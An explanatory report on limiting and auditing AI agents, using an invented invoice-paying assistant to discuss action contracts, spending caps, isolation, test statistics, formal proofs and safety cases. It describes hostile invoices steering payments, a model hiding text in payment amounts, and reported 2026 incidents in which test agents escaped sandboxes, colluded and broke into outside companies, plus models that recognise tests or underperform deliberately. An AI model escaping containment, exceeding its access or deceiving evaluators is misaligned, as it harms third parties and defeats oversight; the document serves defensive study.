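
Even with narrow access to data, the invoice assistant makes payments, and a hostile invoice might lead its model to request a payment the company doesn't owe. The company therefore puts ordinary software between the model and everything the system can change. The model can only write a request, such as to pay a particular supplier €3,000, and the software either carries it out or rejects it.

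Limits of this kind hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the code that enforces them is correct and correctly configured. The €5,000 ceiling would fail if a programming mistake made the software check the first line of an invoice instead of the total. It would also fail if the code were correct but misconfigured, for example if an engineer left it in test mode after launch, with the ceiling switched off. Correct configuration includes closing every route to the bank that bypasses the check.

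### Action contracts

An action contract defines one action the system may request, in a form that software can enforce. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a design in which each contract lists the fields the model has to fill in, who may request the action, the checks on the request and the code that carries it out. Each field is typed, meaning it accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or an amount of money.

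A contract for the invented assistant's payment action could look like this:

| Field | What it accepts | Check before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The identifier that the software gave the invoice on arrival | Nobody has paid this invoice yet |
| Supplier | A number on the supplier register | Nobody has changed the bank details in the past ten working days |
| Purchase order | The number of an open order with that supplier | The order covers the amount, and the month's payments against it stay within €5,000 |
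| Amount | Euros and cents, from 0.01 to 5,000.00 | The day's total stays within its cap |

The contract has no field for a bank account, because the payment software takes the account from the register. It also has no free-text field, in keeping with clause 7 of the specification.

In Sohail and Haider's design, before the model makes a request, the software shows it only the actions the current user may perform. If a permission check hits an error, the software hides that action. When the model requests an action, the software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same rules it applies to human users. If a name matches several customers, the software returns the matches and asks the user to choose. A new action becomes available only when an operator publishes a new version of the action list, so an auditor has a numbered document to compare with the specification.

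### An experiment with 25 tasks

Sohail and Haider tested the design in a working customer-management application. They wrote 25 tasks, most of them meant to provoke a particular failure. In one, a user asks to update "John's" phone number when three clients have that name. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attempted each task once with all the limits on and once with the permission filter, the checks on the request's contents and the user's confirmation turned off. The application's own security checks stayed on throughout.

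| | All limits on | Three limits off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed further human input | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per action in ordinary tasks | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

Sohail and Haider also compared both versions with people doing the tasks by hand, but they took the human timings from industry figures without observing anyone themselves. Their claim that the limited system worked 13.5 times as fast as a person is therefore only a rough estimate.

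Both unsafe actions changed the wrong client's record. Each time, the user had permission and the request was valid, so it passed the application's own checks. Those checks blocked three actions the user had no permission to perform and three attempts to reach another workspace's records. The invoice assistant could similarly confuse two suppliers whose names are alike, so its contract requires an order number that belongs to the supplier.

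The higher completion rate matches Hong and colleagues' finding for an in-car assistant, and the explanation is similar. When a request lacked a client's email address, the limited version named the missing field and the model asked the user for it. With the limits off, the model received a general error message and guessed, and it succeeded on its third attempt.

The study is too small to show much. If the limits made no difference to safety, each of the two unsafe actions would be equally likely to occur in either version, and both would occur in the less limited version a quarter of the time. Even if the 25 tasks were a random sample of real requests, finding no unsafe actions would still be compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

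The difference in completed tasks is less likely to be chance, because the limited version completed every task that the other did and six more. But five of those six involved ambiguous names or multi-step jobs, which the system relied on features that Sohail and Haider had switched off to handle. All the multi-step jobs failed without the confirmation step, but a system designed to work without it might have done better. Sohail and Haider also built the system they tested, and they used one application and one model for the formal comparison. Because they switched off all three limits together, the results can't show which one helped.

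They argue that limits enforced by code don't need many trials, because the same code gives the same result every time. The results are consistent, but three or four trials cannot show that the code is right for inputs nobody tried. For example, an early version of their system worked out a user's permissions only once, at the start of a session, and missed later changes such as a new role.

### Confirmation above a threshold

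A company can have a person approve the riskier actions and let the software carry out the rest. In the invented company, a clerk would need the whole working day to approve all 200 invoices. If 10% of invoices exceed €2,000 and the clerk approves only those, the work takes 48 minutes.

The clerk has to approve the exact action the software will take. In Sohail and Haider's design, the user sees each planned action and can remove some. An approval given in one conversation cannot authorize actions in another. The invented company's screen should show the supplier, order and amount from the payment request next to the original invoice. If it showed the model's summary instead, a hostile invoice could influence what the clerk reads.

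Nobody reviews payments below the threshold, so a hijacked assistant could send out almost €400,000 in a day by making 200 payments of €1,999.

### Caps on rate and spending

Without a daily cap, 200 payments of €5,000 could lose €1,000,000 in a day. The purchase order check would normally keep the loss well below this, but a cap still works if that check fails. Clause 5 of the specification caps payments at €400,000 a day. A cap of €100,000 would reduce the possible loss further, but it would also delay some genuine payments.

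If invoices average €400, an ordinary day's 200 invoices total €80,000, and the lower cap delays none of them. But if 250 invoices averaging €1,000 arrive on one day at the end of the month, the software pays €100,000 and holds back the other €150,000. Each ordinary day afterwards leaves room for another €20,000, so the backlog takes eight working days to clear. Paying in order of due date would put most of the delay on bills not yet due, and a clerk could release urgent ones. The €400,000 cap would not delay any of these payments.

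A daily cap of €100,000 still allows a loss of €500,000 if nobody notices a fault for five days, so the software should alert somebody whenever the cap stops a payment. It should also count refused requests, because a sudden increase may mean that an invoice containing malicious instructions has influenced the model or that the model keeps retrying something it can't do.

### Isolation

Isolation limits where a system can connect. The strictest form is an air gap, which cuts a machine off from every outside network. The invoice assistant has to reach the payment software, so it cannot be air-gapped. Clause 7 instead allows connections to five internal destinations and blocks all others.

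Those five destinations also need checking, because a program the assistant can reach may have its own internet connection. If the supplier database could fetch web pages, the assistant might reach the web through it, even if the assistant's own network settings blocked web access. The isolating software can also have faults. The Hindustan Times editorial *Perils of independent, artificial minds* points out that people write the software for a sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs), and that it has defects like any other software.

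### Dividing the work among limited agents

Some harms require several abilities or permissions at once. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes dividing a system among several agents so that none of them has everything needed to cause such a harm. Each agent has limits on its information, computation, authority or available actions, and designed interfaces control what passes between agents.

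The clearest example is to assign each of the three conditions that Willison identified for data theft to a different agent. One agent could summarise the private data, another could read the untrusted content in a sandbox, and a third could send messages that a checker has approved. Data could then leave only through an interface where software can record, filter or block it.

The hypothetical company could split its assistant into two agents, in a design similar to CaMeL's. One agent would read the invoices, and the other would request payments without ever seeing the invoice text. An auditor could test each agent against its own contract and check the logs to see which agent proposed a payment and which approved it.

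But a system can be unsafe even if every part meets its contract. Hyland and colleagues write this as P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G, where P₁ to Pₙ are the parts' contracts and G is the safety requirement for the whole system. Suppose the company wants to pay out no more than €100,000 a day and runs two copies of the invoice assistant. Each copy counts only its own payments and stops at €100,000, as its contract requires, so together they can pay €200,000. The company can fix this by keeping the count in the payment software that both copies use. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a group of agents that failed in a similar way, leaking data even though CaMeL protected each agent.

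A second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A checker that misses 5% of forged invoices lets 20 out of 400 through. A second checker with the same miss rate but unrelated mistakes would miss about one of those 20. If both checkers run on the same model and share its blind spots, all 20 might get through.

Hyland and colleagues also warn that agents can collude, hide forbidden information in permitted messages, or recombine their abilities by delegating work to one another. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments. The remaining work they list includes comparing this approach with single-agent systems and proving when local guarantees make the whole system safe.

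### Isolation failures in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models under test had reached outside organisations from environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's test machines were not meant to have internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied extra software packages for some tasks, and that service had internet access to download them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used the service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work separately also exchanged messages and shared what they had found.

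OpenAI's technical report shows that staff noticed signs of the problem several times:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message channel and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message channel or its significance. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to a test. | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. |
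| 5 July | An alert followed a failure of the package service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known faults. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of login credentials. | OpenAI began stopping tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. |

Agents had reached the internet again by 8 July through a different flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier events.

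OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The law firm Allens argues in *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) that companies should not treat a sandbox as a reason to weaken other controls without assessing the new risks. OpenAI's decision to relax the safeguards depended on the sandbox's isolation, so the failure of that isolation undermined both protections. OpenAI concluded that security controls should be independent of one another.

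OpenAI's findings also support a cap on the effort a system may spend on one task. The agents that drove the incident had used very large amounts of computation, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. A tighter limit on computation and an approved way to give up might have stopped some of the agents earlier. The invoice assistant's software could stop work on an invoice after a few minutes and refer it to a clerk.

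Anthropic's isolation failed when a testing partner misconfigured an environment and accidentally left it connected to the internet. Claude models then broke into three real companies, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems after a similar mistake. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* that Google confirmed Gemini had hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities, but does not say which limit failed.

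Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, distinguishes barriers that models defeated, as at OpenAI, from barriers that people had misconfigured, as at Anthropic. An auditor needs different tests for the two. By trying to reach an outside website before each run, a tester can discover within minutes that an environment was left open by mistake. At OpenAI, that test could have been falsely reassuring, because the network controls refused at least one direct connection while the route through the package service remained open. Finding that route required examining the package service itself, which had a previously unreported flaw.

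### Whether better engineering is enough

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, as CNA reported. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the list had grown to 499 names by 19 October. *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, quotes their three recommendations:

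- Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should adopt highly reliable containment immediately, with an air gap as the initial default.
- An international body should set standards for methods that allow more access than an air gap, such as an internet connection, and should keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations must report incidents involving such failures to that body, and the reports should eventually become public.

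The letter creates no such body and has no legal force, as Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) notes. According to the article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the letter, believes some of the breaches could have been prevented by basic measures such as separating the test environment and reducing the systems' permissions.

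Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He called the incidents "totally preventable" in an interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) and said "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He regards the incidents as engineering failures and sees no evidence in them of a danger to humanity. He also said the agents did exactly what people had asked, whereas OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

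According to InfoCom, the signatories, like LeCun, blame poor basic security, but they also see a problem in the models' behaviour and want more research on both. Hinton doubts that people can keep control simply by outthinking the models. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* reports his argument that each gain in ability makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do when it finds a way past its limits. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that making containment robust will probably take years, while AI capabilities are advancing much faster.

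LeCun's explanation fits the Anthropic and Meta cases well, since correct settings would probably have contained those models. It also fits OpenAI's failure to act on the earlier warnings. But OpenAI blocked the faults it knew about and restarted the tests, and the isolation failed again within about a day. This suggests that a sandbox that contains one model may not contain a later model that is better at finding flaws. An air gap is less exposed to this problem because it removes the connection, but it also rules out any task that needs one. The invented company needs its five permitted connections, so it should keep them simple enough to inspect and inspect them again whenever it installs a more capable model.

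## Gathering evidence that the limits hold

The hypothetical company can read its network settings to see that the invoice assistant connects to five internal destinations, but it cannot inspect the model in the same way to learn how often the assistant will pay a forged invoice. The company should therefore sort its claims by the kind of evidence each allows before it tests any of them.

| Claim | Available evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
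|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no route to the internet. | Structural: the network settings, and the connections of every machine it can reach | The inspector overlooks a route. |
| The assistant pays wrongly less than once in 10,000 invoices. | Statistical: the number of failures in many test runs | Real invoices differ from the test invoices. |
| The model cannot help someone design a pathogen. | Failed attempts to bring out the ability | Somebody else tries harder, or in a better way. |

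Structural evidence comes from how a system is built, so it covers inputs that nobody has tried. If the software has no function for changing bank details, no wording on an invoice can make the assistant change them. A tester who reads the code for the €5,000 ceiling and then sees it block a payment of €5,000.01 has learned more than one who watches it block 10,000 payments without reading the code.

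This evidence depends on the inspector having a complete picture of the system, including every machine it can reach, such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents got out. Where a company has a choice, it should still prefer clauses that allow structural evidence, because "the assistant has no mail function" is far easier to support than "the assistant rarely writes to suppliers".

### The rule of three

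Testers can't tell how often the assistant misjudges an invoice by inspecting the code, so they have to run it and count its mistakes. Suppose it pays wrongly with probability p on each invoice, and the runs are independent, so one result doesn't change the chances of another. The probability of n runs in a row without a wrong payment is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

After n clean runs, testers want the largest failure rate p that is still plausible. By convention, they rule out any p that would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time, so the largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

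The last column below applies the bound to the assistant's 50,000 invoices a year.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every two years |

Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, and that rate would still allow about five wrong payments a year, or €25,000 if each is at the ceiling. At 10 seconds per invoice, the runs take about 83 hours on one machine. But someone also has to determine the right answer for every test invoice, which would take a clerk 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Using old invoices with known outcomes avoids most of that work, provided the clerks who handled them made few mistakes.

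If one of the 30,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or nearly eight wrong payments a year. If engineers then fix the fault, they can't count the other 29,999 runs as evidence for the repaired assistant, because it is a different system and the fix may have broken something else. Retrying until a version passes is also unreliable. An assistant that really fails once in 10,000 invoices has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and a company that submits ten such versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes. Testers should set the number of runs in advance and report every attempt, including the failed ones.

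Clause 9 of the specification, which requires the assistant to refer at least 95% of forged invoices to a clerk, needs much less testing because it allows more failures. If the assistant catches all of 59 new forgeries, the clause passes at the same level of confidence. But an assistant that really catches 97% of forgeries would pass this short test only about one time in six, even though that exceeds the requirement. A test with 153 forgeries can allow three misses at the same level of confidence, and the same assistant would pass it about a third of the time. A company that wants a fair result has to pay for a longer test or build an assistant that performs well above the required rate.

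### Where the calculation breaks

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent and that their inputs are like those the system will meet in use. Invoices from the same supplier may not give independent results, because they usually share a layout, and an assistant that misreads a layout once will probably misread it every time. Suppose the 30,000 test invoices come from 2,000 suppliers, with 15 from each. In the worst case, the testers have only 2,000 independent results, so the bound is 3/2,000. If the suppliers send equal numbers of invoices in use, that bound allows 75 wrong payments a year.

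The second assumption fails when the world changes, sometimes because of the system itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. That is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time. They also point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the test conditions would then no longer match those on the road.

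An adversary can make a model fail far more often than it did in random tests. Suppose one wording in a million makes the model accept a forged invoice. A random test of 30,000 invoices has a 3% chance of including that wording. But a fraudster who finds it can put it on every invoice they send, and the failure rate then depends on how many they send. If the company uses a model that anyone can download, the fraudster can search for the wording on their own computer, with as many attempts as they need.

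Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They add that someone who tampers with a model in training could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find by testing. Testers who deliberately attack the system will find more weaknesses than random invoices would, but if they find none, they still can't estimate how often the system will fail. The company therefore has to rely on its structural limits against deliberate attacks. Even a fraudster whose wording fools the system needs an open purchase order, and clause 5 caps payments against that order at €5,000 a month.

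### Testing for an ability the model should lack

When a developer says that its model cannot help design a pathogen, testers try to make it help, a process called elicitation. They write better prompts, give the model tools and more computing time, let it try repeatedly, or train it further on the subject. One success refutes the claim, but failure shows only that these testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had.

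The rule of three doesn't help here. If 300 attempts fail, testers can put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of similar attempts, but the claim concerns the best attempt anyone could make, including with methods nobody has invented yet. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, makes a similar point about evaluations in general. An evaluation uses a finite set of questions, but users can rephrase their requests or build software that calls the model many times in complicated ways, and there are even more possible arrangements than possible questions. A clean result therefore gives little confidence about what a user might get the model to do.

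Evaluators also often have much less time than the people who might misuse the model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with Astra before its public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Someone who wants to misuse a released model can take months and use any techniques published in the meantime.

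Testers can make a negative result more informative by reporting what they tried, how long it took and what expertise they had. The test should include further training, since the removal experiments showed how quickly a suppressed ability can return. Testers can also check their own skill by having a colleague hide a harmless ability in a copy of the model. If they can't find it, their failure to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Testers should date even a good negative result, because better elicitation may later overturn it without any change to the model.

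The invented company needs some of this evidence too, because the assistant's structural limits hold only if its model cannot break the software that enforces them. Evidence from elicitation is weaker than evidence that the software works as written.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluations also rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. This is an insider's judgement and doesn't include a measure of how often models recognise tests. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test, so evaluators miss an ability it has.

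Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task. He also said it is very difficult to make results informative about settings other than the one tested. The two remarks are compatible, but anyone who relies on this evidence has to explain why it would apply in settings that weren't tested.

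Suppose the assistant's model recognises 90% of the test invoices as tests and reads those more carefully. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 runs would then show how it treats ordinary invoices. The bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or 50 wrong payments a year, and the testers could not tell this from their results.

The company can reduce the problem by making tests hard to distinguish from real work. It could mix test invoices with real ones, using the formats real suppliers use, and have the payment software stop the resulting payments just before they reach the bank. It could also have a clerk recheck a random sample of real payments each month. The €5,000 ceiling doesn't need these measures, because the code that enforces it only compares two numbers and works the same way in tests and in real use.

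### The argument that verification is impossible

Some critics think that proof can never fill the gaps left by testing. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, retells an argument that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021 about superintelligent machines. It rests on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly for every program. With the step from halting to harm filled in, the argument runs as follows:

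1. The AI can run any program that any computer can run, and the state of the world may supply any program as its input.
2. There is some harmful action that the AI could carry out in a finite time.
3. Perfect containment needs a checker that always finishes and always says correctly whether a given AI, in a given state of the world, will carry out that action.
4. Take any program P, and build an AI that runs P in a harmless simulation and carries out the harmful action only if P stops. This AI does harm exactly when P stops.
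5. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every P. Nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how they are written, and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. "Never pays more than €5,000" is one of these properties.

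The proof is valid, but the third premise requires one checker that handles every possible program, which is far more than an auditor needs. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, and programmers write these routinely. If the payment software refuses any request for more than 5,000 before doing anything else, a short proof can show that the limit holds for all amounts and invoices.

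A checker is also possible if it is allowed to answer "I don't know". The company could reject any software that the checker fails to approve. Some safe programs would be rejected, and their developers would have to rewrite them more simply. The company could go further and require every program to come with a proof that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues compare such a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one, and nobody has to understand the proof.

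The argument does apply to a system that may write and run any program, since that system satisfies the first premise. Haider quotes Klein (2015) as saying that if someone wants a system with truly unexpected behaviour, nobody can verify that it is safe. This is a good reason to keep such behaviour out of the parts that enforce the limits. Haider is writing about superintelligent systems that improve themselves, and accepts that checks with a small error rate remain useful even there.

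Engineers can't prove that the assistant will recognise a forged invoice because its neural network has billions of parameters and "forged" has no precise definition. Undecidability isn't the obstacle here either. A single pass through the network always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative guarantees about their effects. They compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their approach has three parts:

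- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The daily payment cap in clause 5 of the invoice assistant's specification could have a guarantee of this kind. The specification to be proved would be that no more than €400,000 leaves the company's account in a day. The world model would describe the payment software, its running total and the bank. The proof would show that no sequence of requests can take the total over the cap.

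The company can assume in its proof that the language model may request any payment at any time, so it doesn't need to predict what the model will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach for people, who are also too complex to model exactly. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving the specification for every one. Because the proof doesn't depend on predicting the model, the limits on a bounded system are much easier to prove than good behaviour by the model inside it.

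Even if the proof is correct, the account can still lose money it shouldn't. If the connection drops and the bank carries out one request twice, the payment software records one payment but two leave the account. The error is in the world model, which assumes that each request produces one transfer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the company makes 50,000 payments a year, the property holds for the whole year with a probability of at least about 95%. The company would have to estimate ε from the bank's records, so even with a mathematical proof, the assurance depends partly on statistical evidence.

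Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read and check. Standard tests are at level 2, and automated attacks that learn from the system's responses are at level 4. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has covered. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, which the proofs left out.

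Writing the specification is harder when the task is open-ended. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with narrower targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down so that others can challenge them. That is a fair reply to people who trust tests instead, though the written assumptions may still be wrong.

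### What ARIA had demonstrated by 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. The programme was to test this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and convince scientists that powerful AI should run only with a gatekeeper.

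ARIA has since changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models, and was working with companies to build and test AI tools.

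*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann published in May 2026 as the new director, says international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It moves £18 million from the cancelled work to tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people check them. It reports no completed demonstration of a gatekeeper. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so its main results may still come.

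Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, an earlier American programme run by the defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers used formally verified components, including seL4, a small operating-system core, and these withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can make software much harder to break into, but the proofs covered conventional software, not the judgement of an AI model. They were also expensive, because the work required has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. Those running the newer programme hope AI can reduce that cost.

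Dalrymple now describes the aim as containing an AI that nobody has proved safe. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he compares such an AI to uranium in a containment vessel. Inside the vessel, the AI writes software and proves that the software meets certain criteria, and people take out and deploy only the software. The invented company could get its payment software this way. Its engineers would then spend their time on the criteria, because a valid proof that the software follows the wrong rule would still pass every check. Ammann likewise expects that, as AI systems take over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely.

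### A safety case for one clause

By this stage the company has network settings, test counts, reports of failed attacks and perhaps a proof. Someone still has to explain why this evidence shows that the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends doing so in a safety case, a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise describes the argument as defensible in a particular context. A safety case for this company's assistant would therefore provide little evidence that the same model is safe in a hospital.

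Researchers disagree about how much of the method carries over to the most capable general models, but a narrow system is the easier case. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025) propose one approach for both kinds of system. It covers the whole system and keeps older rules of safety engineering, such as effort in proportion to the risk and traceability, which means that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence.

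Under clause 7 of the invented specification, the assistant cannot send text to anyone outside the company. The argument that this limit holds needs separate evidence that text can leave only through the machine's connections, that there are five of them, and that none can carry the model's text to an outsider.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine connects only to the payment software, the clerks' queue and three databases. | Network settings, and failed attempts to connect elsewhere | A setting that changes after the inspection |
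| The databases cannot pass text on. | The login can only read, and the databases have no outside connections | A database function that fetches web pages |
| The clerks' queue cannot send text out. | The code shows plain text, and a test link does not work | A clerk who copies the text into an email |
| The payment software sends no text from the model. | The payment request has no free-text field, and the software writes the reference line | Information hidden in the amount |

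The last column is the most useful part of the argument, because filling it in makes the company look for reasons why the clause might be false. A rule for clerks can address the problem in the third row, but the limit then depends on clerks following the rule instead of on the system's structure. The fourth row describes a real gap. There are 500,000 possible payment amounts and only 456,976 combinations of four letters, so a hijacked model could encode any four-letter word in the amount of a single payment to the hijacker.

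If the company finds that requiring exact matches with purchase orders is too slow, it could accept the leak, since the hijacker would need a separate invoice for every four letters. The company would then have to state this in the safety case and drop the claim in clause 7 that the assistant cannot send any text.

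## Carrying out the audit

The company in our example wrote its own safety case, so a bank or insurer relying on it has only the company's word that the evidence is accurate and complete. An outside auditor can check the evidence by examining the system directly. Suppose the company hires an auditor after the invoice assistant has been running for six months.

### Agreeing on the claims and the standard

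The auditor and the company first agree on which claims the audit will cover and how to judge them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI verify each company's own claims and also assess its practices against outside standards. Otherwise a company could pass by claiming very little, for example only that it thought about safety before releasing a system. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced generally accepted criteria for such systems in enough detail.

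The invented company has an easier task, because each of the ten clauses in its specification comes with a test. But the company wrote the clauses itself, so the auditor should also check what the clauses leave out.

The scope needs just as much care. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the company, because the company may run other, riskier versions. For example, an audit of the head office's invoice assistant won't reveal that a foreign subsidiary uses its own copy with a higher payment ceiling. The dates matter too. The period OpenAI chose for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack left out the earlier warnings.

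Before testing starts, the auditor should write down the planned tests, the number of runs and the pass marks, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. An auditor can do both as long as they identify in the report any tests added later.

### What each kind of access allows

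The auditor then needs access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into several kinds, which the table lists in simplified form. Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews to the last kind.

| Access | What the auditor can see or use | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The system's answers to the auditor's inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, and attacks developed on other models |
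| Some internals ("grey-box") | For example, the probability the model gives each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Full internals ("white-box") | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Stronger automated attacks, study of what the model represents internally, and searches for suppressed abilities |
| Documents, code and people ("outside-the-box") | Designs, source code, training data, internal test results and staff | Checks on how the developer worked, better-aimed tests, and tracing faults to their causes |

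An auditor limited to queries could send the invoice assistant forged invoices and see whether the system pays them. If it refuses all of them, the auditor can't tell whether the model recognised the forgeries or the payment software found no matching purchase order. Casper and colleagues object to query-only audits in general for the same reason, that they prevent auditors from studying a system's parts separately.

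They have three other objections. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the test results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached those decisions.

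An auditor with full access to a model's internals can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts, but several methods work. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on the 2023 models GPT-4 and Claude 2 using other models they could fully inspect, then tried them on the closed ones. Such attacks often look like gibberish, so a person writing test prompts would be unlikely to find them.

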